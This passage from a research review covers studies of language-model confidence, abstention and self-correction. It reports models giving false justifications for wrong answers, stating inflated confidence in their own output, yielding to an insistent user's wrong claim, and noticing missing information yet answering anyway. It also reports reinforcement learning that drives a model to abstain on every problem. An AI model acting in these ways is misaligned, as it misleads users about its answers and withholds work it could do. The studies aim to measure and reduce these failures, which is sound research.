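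Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both judgements in one response. They rewarded the early one according to how close it came to the share of attempts at the question that succeeded, and the late one according to whether that particular answer was right. On TriviaQA, their 30-billion-parameter model's early confidence averaged 0.899 when it went on to answer correctly and 0.885 when it didn't. Its late confidence averaged 0.797 for right answers and 0.525 for wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong answers was wider for the late judgement in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

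Finlay and colleagues explain that early estimates tend to collapse to a few values in this kind of training, so the near-identical early numbers aren't evidence that the question contained so little information. The reward compares attempts at the same question, and these all share one early target, so there is little difference between them to learn from. The larger model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.508 when the researchers rewarded only early confidence, and 0.787 to 0.811 with methods that rewarded only late confidence.

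### Predicting the late judgement early

If late judgements are better but slower, an early predictor might learn to imitate them. Kale's method, future confidence distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a probe on activations recorded after the answer, using right-or-wrong labels. For each answer, it outputs a confidence t between 0 and 1.
2. Train a second predictor on activations recorded before the answer, choosing its weights to minimise the sum of (prediction − t)².
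3. Use only the second predictor on new questions, so that no answer is necessary.

The early predictor still can't identify which of several possible answers the model will give, but q is a less noisy target to learn from than right-or-wrong labels. In the earlier example with drafts at 0.9 and 0.1, the labels and the values of q both average 0.5, but the labels have a variance of 0.25 and the values of q have a variance of 0.16. Learning from q should therefore give a steadier estimate of the same p, provided that the late probe is reasonably accurate.

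The table shows average AUROCs for the five open models. "Share recovered" is the distilled predictor's gain over the early probe, divided by the late probe's gain.

| Domain | Early probe | Distilled predictor | Late probe | Share recovered | Share that Kale reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 58% | 66.1% |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 72% | 58.5% |
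| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 53% | 31.7% |

Kale's percentages don't match those calculated from the averages. They may be averages of each model's percentage, and the two methods can give very different results when the gaps are this small. Depending on the domain and the calculation, distillation recovers between a third and three quarters of the advantage of waiting.

Kale also found that distillation beat an ordinary early probe when both had only 25 training examples. But the distilled predictor's targets came from a late probe trained on the full training set, so the distilled predictor benefited indirectly from many more marked answers. The predictors carried over to new datasets in the same domain, but not reliably from one domain to another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same limit when they applied a trivia probe to word problems.

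### When the late judgement is worse

A language model that judges late may be misled by evidence that an ideal judge could ignore. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Before each task was attempted, a model read the code and the task and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Afterwards, it reviewed the agent's proposed change and estimated the chance again.

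The early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than the late ones in all three models. The early and late AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger. After reviewing the changes, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, against a true rate of 35%.

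Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts from what makes the task hard. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because it was uncertain which internal setting of the Chromium browser the change would need. The reviewer judged the finished code sensible and gave it 82%, but the code failed. When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs, the late AUROC rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but fell to 0.55 for GPT. For Claude and Gemini, at least, the problem may be partly how the reviewer interprets the evidence.

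*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the opposite when it tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. For all eight, judgements made after the task were more accurate than forecasts made before it. But the models also became more confident, and some were still badly overconfident after the task, when their ECE ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

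Late judgements may have a higher AUROC only because the model has a better idea by then of how hard the question is, and not because it has assessed its particular answer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's overall failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Among attempts at a single task, it does no better than chance because it gives them all the same score.

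A late judge can do better than chance within a question, because it can distinguish between attempts. Testing this requires several attempts at each question. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that with one attempt per question, difficulty alone could produce any AUROC, however high. Kale's experiments have this design, with deterministic decoding and one answer per question.

Late signals often look much weaker when researchers compare attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined a measure of how certain a model was of the tokens in its reasoning. The measure ranked a right attempt above a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same one. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC of 0.799 mostly reflects those pairs. *Rethinking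 Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that predictors do much worse when they rank attempts at the same question.

Attempts to predict an agent's failure from its work so far also do little better than chance early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found early AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task. After 20 turns, the AUROC had reached 0.65 in one collection of programming runs but was still at chance in another. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), predictors that used the agent's work were not detectably better than predictions based only on the task's difficulty and which model was running.

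These results concern token certainty and unfinished work, and a model may judge its answer more accurately when it reviews the finished version. Kirin's comparison of right and wrong responses to the same question suggests that activations can contain some information about a particular attempt. But part of the advantage Ni and colleagues measured for late judgements could still come from a better estimate of the question's difficulty.

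### Right answers withheld

Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.6. Of 100 drafts, half have a probability q = 0.9 of being right and half have q = 0.1. An ideal early judgement gives every draft a confidence of 0.5, so the model withholds all 100, including 50 right answers. With an ideal late judgement, it withholds only the 50 weak drafts, including 5 right answers.

A better judge may still withhold more right answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts have q = 0.9 and the other 50 have q = 0.5, so the early confidence is 0.7 for all of them. With a threshold of 0.6, the early judge releases every draft, including 30 wrong answers. The late judge withholds the 50 weaker drafts, 25 of which are right, and releases only 5 wrong answers. That threshold makes sense if a wrong answer does 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. On that scale, the late judge scores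 45 − 7.5 = 37.5 and the early judge scores 70 − 45 = 25.

No study seems to have measured how often early and late abstentions by the same model withhold right answers. Two related studies don't separate early abstentions from late ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for wrong answers and examined 44 abstentions. The abstentions that avoided an error read much like the abstentions on problems that models with lower penalties often solved. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. Eight models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% on multiple-choice questions whose options included the right answer, and replacing that answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

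The confidence data allow a rough estimate of the share of withheld answers that would have been right. This estimate assumes that half of a model's answers are right, that the model withholds the half in which it has least confidence, and that its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the AUROC is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the share is Φ(−z/√2). The percentages below are calculated under these assumptions, not measured.

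| Model and task | AUROC, early → late | Withheld answers that would be right, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics (Ni and colleagues) | 0.785 → 0.884 | 29% → 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, factual questions (Ni and colleagues) | 0.650 → 0.725 | 39% → 34% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics (Kale) | 0.719 → 0.751 | 34% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics (Kale) | 0.500 → 0.791 | 50% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | 0.64 → 0.55 | 40% → 46% |

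On these figures, waiting to judge usually keeps some right answers from being withheld, but seldom most of them. Even with the best late signal in the table, a fifth of the withheld answers would have been right.

To measure this directly, researchers would have to make a model answer every question and let it choose whether to abstain, once before answering and once after. The first two phases of the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues provide half of this design, so their data could show how many correct answers the model withheld by abstaining early. The experiment had no phase in which the model could withdraw an answer it had just given.

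## Can a model take back an answer?

A judgement that comes after the answer helps only if the model can act on it. By then the answer is already part of the text that shapes every later token, and the model can't delete it. The model can take back a "No" only by writing something that contradicts it. Training text seldom contains such reversals, because people usually fix their mistakes before anyone reads them, so what follows a "No" nearly always supports it.

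Suppose a model has to say whether a number is prime, and gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45. Greedy decoding picks "No". If 99 in 100 explanations that follow a "No" in the training text support it, the model will almost certainly go on to explain why the number isn't prime, even though "Yes" was nearly as probable when it chose its answer.

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't detect the error, or because it detects the error but continues anyway. It may also abandon a correct answer when a user objects. These failures need different remedies, and a failure to detect an error can easily look like a failure to act on it.

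### How one wrong word leads to others

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in a single step. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 95.7% of its responses, and ChatGPT did so in 98.4%. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT only 39.9%.

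The models also gave false reasons for their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked each model about its false claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately.

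The design exaggerates how bad the models were. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, and GPT-4's accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must have been biased towards the wrong word. The claims in the follow-up were all false, so the rejection rates don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. In one response, ChatGPT miscounted the flights leaving a city, which led it to mention a flight that did not exist. Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes less probable tokens more likely, hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which an apology and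 a correct solution follow a wrong one.

Reasoning models have since changed both conditions for snowballing, because they write their working before they answer and their training data contains many reversals. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in several training datasets. The median example contained none in each of five ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 in one large reasoning dataset and 170 in another. An early false step can still mislead later ones, but these models have been trained on many examples of how to recover.

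### The same error from the model and from the user

To find out whether models fail to correct errors that they could correct, Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it. If the model's response already contained that statement, the model simply ended the response. Tsui's measure of this difference is

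blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections cut it by 76.0%. So the models knew enough to correct errors like these but seldom started to. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

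The effect may depend on where the error appears rather than on who wrote it. An error in the user's message gives the model a new turn in which to reply, whereas after finishing a sentence of its own, the model would naturally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design can't separate these explanations. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists several methods that improve self-correction, including reinforcement learning, but notes that none explains why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

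Planted errors also differ from those that models make themselves. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models might catch some of the rest under other conditions, but many probably reflect missing knowledge. We therefore can't infer much from the 64.5% figure about how many ordinary mistakes a change of speaker would fix.

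*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used a similar swap to measure confidence. The researchers showed six open models each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn, as either the model's answer or the user's. Average confidence was 16 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer when they measured it with P(True), 18 points higher when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a phrase. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46 for Qwen3 30B with phrases.

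As a simple remedy, the researchers propose presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This improved calibration, but three of the four options were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have done the same. The improvement doesn't mean the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Withdrawing an answer unprompted

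Users rarely ask a model to check its answer, so it matters whether models withdraw mistakes on their own. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and Jia asked the models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model contradicted it when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. Then they let the model continue from the answer.

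The models withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. One reason they didn't withdraw more is that they sometimes stopped too soon. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama 3.1 8B ended its response straight after the name 74% of the time. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to force the model to continue, it withdrew 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. But adding "is" made no difference on questions that asked for the child of a celebrity's parent. Qwen2.5 7B hardly ever stopped early, yet it withdrew only 11% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions.

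A probe suggests a more basic reason why models fail to take back wrong answers. Yang and Jia trained it on right and wrong answers from other datasets and applied it just after the model's answer. It was much better at predicting whether the model would withdraw the answer than whether the answer was wrong. They conclude that, at that moment, the model's internal signal often marks a wrong answer as right, even though the model can produce the facts that refute it. If so, models that seem to hide what they know have mostly failed to detect the error.

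Steering the signal suggests that it helps cause withdrawals. Pushing it towards "wrong" at the last token of the answer made the models withdraw over 70% of all their answers, and pushing it towards "right" almost stopped withdrawals. Steering changed how often the models withdrew answers, but didn't make them better at choosing which ones to withdraw. With "is" added, the push towards "wrong" made Llama withdraw 97% of its wrong answers and nearly all its right ones.

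Fine-tuning was more selective. Afterward, Llama withdrew 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, but the share of withdrawn answers that were in fact wrong fell from 90% to 78%. Right and wrong answers were about equally common in the test, so Llama must also have withdrawn about 24% of its right answers, up from 3%.

Without such training, reversals in the middle of a response seem to be rare. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the first token misrepresented the whole response in only 2.4% of cases, mostly because the model started to answer and then abstained. The rate did not exceed 4.2% for any combination of model and benchmark.

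Even 2.4% may be too high an estimate of real withdrawals. A response such as "The passage does not say" begins with a token that counts as answering, but the model has taken nothing back. The labels can also miss a correction. When a question wrongly assumed that many of Labour's key figures had returned to parliament, Ministral 3B replied that "Labour's key figures did not return". The researchers count this as an unsupported answer, although it corrects the false premise.

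### Checking an answer on request

Language models seldom check their answers unless asked. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, judge each answer, and then answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was better at spotting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, even plausible ones. The two kinds of wrong answer differ in more than their source, since the model's own errors are by definition the answers it found most probable.

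Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong and 27% of those it had accepted. Only about a third of the new answers were correct, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma's stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe on the line break after the answer, where Gemma stores information about its confidence, scored 0.61, which is too weak to help much in deciding when a model should try again. The same kind of probe scored 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers supplied the wrong answers.

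### Recognising an unanswerable question and answering anyway

Gemma's main problem is detection. Reasoning models offer better evidence that a model can detect a problem without acting on it, because they sometimes state the problem in their traces. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The researchers told the models in the prompt to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information.

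The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing detail and solved the resulting problem. Others kept returning to the gap until they reached the 10,000-token limit, a behavior Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation.

The researchers then interrupted these failed traces at each "wait" in the endless traces and at each paragraph break in the others, and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of the endless traces and in a smaller but notable share of those that ended in an invented answer. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but that request reveals that something is wrong with the problem.

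Linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. Each reading averaged the probe's output over all the tokens so far, so part of the improvement may come from averaging out noise.

In the failed traces, the models wrote "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points than in traces that ended in abstention, and with lower confidence. They seem to have recognized the problem only weakly or intermittently, rather than reaching a settled conclusion and ignoring it, so "err knowingly" is too strong a description of these results.

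Liu and colleagues' remedy is to monitor the model's activations during reasoning for signs that the problem is unanswerable, and to intervene to encourage abstention when those signs appear. The table shows the results on their main dataset.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems, before → after | Right on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
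| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Some of the gain may come from ending the reasoning sooner. Dynasor-CoT, which was designed to save computation, stops a model once its intermediate answers agree. It raised abstention in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 21.1% to 56.3%, though accuracy on answerable problems fell to 62.7%.

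### New evidence and an insistent user

A model may be more likely to drop an answer when it receives evidence against it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, recorded wrong answers that four open models gave to difficult research questions when they had no sources. They then put each wrong answer into a new conversation and supplied passages containing the right one. In one version, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own confident statement. In another, a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the model the same passages and no earlier answer.

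| Model | Model's own confident answer | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models almost always dropped their own wrong answer once they had the evidence. The fourth, Nemotron, often repeated its wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3% under pressure from the user.

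Pressure from the insistent user can also make a model miss questions that it otherwise answers correctly. With the same passages and no such user, gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, it no longer answered 67 of them correctly. It abstained on 34, agreed with the user on 19 and failed in other ways on the rest. Some of the abstentions may only mean that it could not confirm the user's claim. These were separate conversations, so the model never stated the right answer and then took it back.

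Seeing its earlier answer can also lead a model to repeat it when it would otherwise have sensibly abstained. Gemma 4 abstained on 383 questions when given passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. When the conversation included its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, it repeated that answer on 160 of those questions.

Agents that had to search for the evidence themselves often didn't open it. Pagadala and colleagues put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Even when they gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start, in 19 of 51 runs the model kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

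### When reversal works

Withdrawing an answer is easier for a model than replacing it, because the model doesn't have to produce the right one. Gemma's trivia results allow a rough comparison. About 1,770 of its 7,227 answers were wrong, and answering again reduced the number of wrong answers by about 270. Withdrawing every answer it flagged would instead have removed about 570 wrong answers and 110 right ones. Of the remaining answers, 81.6% would have been right, compared with 79.2% after revision, but 9% of the questions would have had no answer.

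Neither approach helps much with the roughly 1,200 errors that Gemma accepted as correct. Whether a model can recover from such an error depends on its cause. If the model has the relevant facts but did not use them, a separate question or a few more words may be enough, as with the politician's birthplace. If it learned the wrong winner of the Rosenblatt award, checking will probably produce the same name again, and the model needs a source that gives the right one.

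These two cases look the same from the outside, so it is risky to push a model towards retraction in general, because the push also affects correct answers. Results are better when something first separates the cases, such as a passage that contains the answer or a probe that triggers the intervention only where it seems necessary. Yang and Jia used a separate probe to decide which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to steer. The model then withdrew 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of its withdrawals were justified.

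## Should training make models abstain earlier?

Models rarely take back a wrong answer, so it may be better to train them not to give doubtful ones. Training could teach a model to decline in its first words, before it has drafted anything, or to start reasoning but stop as soon as it finds a good reason not to answer.

### The case for each side

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, argue that a model should stop once it finds that a question lacks necessary information. The reasoning models they tested usually mentioned the gap within the first quarter of the trace. The rest of the trace used computation and gave the models room to invent the missing information.

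*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a question about a man who has physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour. The question asks for the total cost without saying how many hours he had. Qwen3-4B wrote that there was not enough information, but then reasoned that such problems usually expect a number, assumed one hour a week, and answered $750. It would have been right if it had stopped after its first statement. Stopping early also means that a model has not produced a draft answer that it might go on to justify.

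The case against earlier abstention is that early judgements are less accurate, so a model that acts on them will withhold more right answers. Some problems also look impossible until someone tries them. Li and Gu's pool of training problems labelled unanswerable includes one that asks for the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees because they add up to 180, but the problem seems to lack a number. A model that declined it at first sight would repeat the labelling mistake.

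### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a chance q of being right can expect to earn

q − c(1 − q)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's probability of being right is q, its expected score for answering is above zero when q > c/(1 + c), so it should answer only above that threshold. The threshold is 50% when c = 1, 75% when c = 3, and 90% when c = 9.

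The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. With c = 3, an answer given with 80% confidence should score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, their average score is −0.6.

The same scoring can measure the benefit of waiting until after a draft to decide whether to answer. Suppose again that half of a model's drafts have a 0.9 chance of being right and half have a 0.1 chance, and that c = 1. Before drafting, the model's chance of being right is 0.5, so its expected score is 0 whether it answers or abstains. If it drafts first and can perfectly tell the two kinds of draft apart, it releases only the better half, which score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Its average over all questions is then 0.4, so waiting is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.4 points per question.

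The value of waiting depends on whether the later judgement would change what the model does. If the drafts had chances of 0.9 and 0.7 of being correct, the model should release both, and judging them would gain nothing. The value also depends on the stakes. With the original drafts and c = 0.25, the model should answer even without judging the draft, and waiting adds only about 0.06. With c = 9, even the good drafts only break even, so waiting adds nothing. Waiting is worth most when the early judgement leaves the model undecided. These figures are upper limits because a real judge makes mistakes.

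### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of language models set c to zero. These tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The threshold is then also zero, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains when it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. Since developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, the tests affect what models learn to do.

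The same paper explains why models have so much to guess about. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the share of facts a model gets wrong after its first training on text will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. The name of a minor award's winner is also likely to appear only once.

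As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A test can either penalise errors or give credit for abstaining, and the two are equivalent. For example, deducting 3 points for each error sets the same confidence threshold as awarding 0.75 points for each abstention. A model that knows the rule can guess when a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, and hold back when it would score lower.

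They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. On SimpleQA this reduced both errors and right answers in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The model abstains late with this method, since it must write both answers before it can decide. The argument about incentives therefore supports more abstention, but not necessarily earlier abstention.

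Training that rewards only right answers should have a similar effect, and Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of it using AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models these were built from. On questions that called for abstaining, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science. In Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, abstention also fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

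One of the reasoning models, s1.1, was more accurate on answerable questions when it had up to 4,096 tokens to think instead of 512, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. Two pairs of models from 2025 are a small sample, but Tsvilodub and colleagues later compared six pairs and also found a larger gap between answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning models.

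### Rewarding abstention without teaching models to give up

Earlier methods taught models to express doubt about what they had failed to learn. R-Tuning sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then trains the model to say after its answer whether it is sure. Another method adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and trains the model to shift probability to that token when its next-word prediction would be wrong. Unlike R-Tuning's statement, this token can replace the answer at the point where the model would commit to it.

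A more direct approach is to reward abstention during reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and t, between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as abstaining. In principle, the model should learn to attempt a problem only when its chance of success exceeds t.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems at the start of training and the reward for abstaining, t, is 0.4. Attempting a problem earns only 0.2 on average, so the model learns to abstain more. It then makes fewer attempts from which it could learn to solve the problems, and once it almost always abstains, there is almost no training signal left. This happened to Qwen3-1.7B with t at 0.4. The worry is similar to the one about problems that look impossible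 until tried, because the model stops attempting problems it might have learned to solve.

Arora and colleagues avoid this collapse by changing what the training maximises. If S is the chance of success on a problem and E is the chance of an error, their objective is

(1 − t) · log S + t · log(1 − E)

The logarithm makes additional successes more valuable when successes are rare. With t = 0.4 and the error rate held fixed, raising the success rate S from 1% to 2% adds 0.6 × log 2 ≈ 0.42 to this objective. The same change adds only 0.006 to the ordinary reward. With the new objective, the same small model learned to solve 21% of its training problems and abstain on 58%.

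The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with five levels of t at once, using an added sentence in each problem to tell the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

The model's caution at the most cautious setting is a large improvement, but these figures show that it still answers too often for the stakes it was trained on. If the model never abstained at the boldest setting, it solved 20.9% of the problems there and 17.8% at the most cautious setting, so about two thirds of the answers it gave at the cautious setting were right. At that setting, t = 0.8, so the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. With the matching penalty of 4 points per error, it would score below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every problem.

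In the example traces, the model writes "I don't know" only after trying a problem and noticing that its steps are inconsistent or that it can't recall a technique. Training the model to abstain more often won't necessarily make it abstain earlier.

### Ten updates on one problem

Some models detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that two open reasoning models still did this after ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and Gu tried to correct this by training on a single problem, without giving the model the correct response.

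The problem gives the price of a payphone call after the sixteenth minute and asks for the cost of a 36-minute call, but leaves out the price of the first 16 minutes. The method, a form of self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the problem. The teacher, which stays frozen, also sees a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information is sufficient and to abstain if it is not. Each update has three steps:

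1. The student writes 32 responses to the problem.
2. At every token of each response, the teacher reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

At each position, the difference that training reduces is

D = Σ S(v) · log( S(v) / T(v) )

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is the average of D over the response, so a long, circular trace doesn't count for more than a short one. Suppose there were only two ways to continue, making an assumption or declining. If the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7, D is about 0.53. If the two agree, D is zero and there is nothing to learn. On most answerable problems they nearly agree, since the instruction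 makes little difference there.

Li and Gu made ten such updates and then tested the updated model without the instruction on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Average tokens on unanswerable questions |
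|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 4,524 |
| Original model with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% | 1,647 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 1,427 |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% | 1,632 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% | 2,117 |

Training on one problem produced the most abstention, but the instruction alone made the model abstain sooner. Training cut the length of traces on unanswerable questions by about half, and the instruction shortened them more.

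Whether the training is worthwhile depends on what share of questions are unanswerable. With c = 1, and counting every other failure as a wrong answer, the trained model outscores the original if more than about 9% of questions are unanswerable, but it outscores the original with the instruction only if more than about 25% are. In the test, 54% of questions were unanswerable. For a system that mostly receives answerable questions, adding the two-sentence instruction to the prompt would be the better choice.

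To find out what had changed, Li and Gu had a judge model read each trace without its final answer and decide whether the trace explicitly identified a problem that prevented a single supported answer. They call it an override when the model identifies such a problem but answers anyway. The original model identified a problem in 316 of the 404 cases and overrode it in 135 of those 316 (42.7%). The override rate fell to 15.2% after two updates and to 4.5% (16 of 356) after ten.

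Li and Gu conclude that training changed what the model does with the information about whether a question is answerable, but left its ability to recognize this intact. As further evidence, they trained probes on the original model to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them unchanged to the trained model. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.957 to 0.955.

That figure appears to come from the end of the trace, just before the final answer, not the end of the prompt. By then the model has often written that something is missing, and a probe could detect this from the trace, so the result doesn't show that the signal before the first word stayed the same. In the text, the model identified a problem in 40 more cases than before, but the 119 fewer overrides account for about three quarters of the 158 additional abstentions. Most of the improvement therefore came from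 the model acting on what it had already written.

The example seems to work because it is missing information. When Li and Gu restored the price of the first 16 minutes, training on the problem left abstention at 45.8%. Five short prompts without numbers, such as one asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule, raised it to 76.7% on average. One control, an ordinary answerable problem about picking apples, fits this explanation less well. Training on it raised abstention to 60.9%, although the model had nothing to decline.

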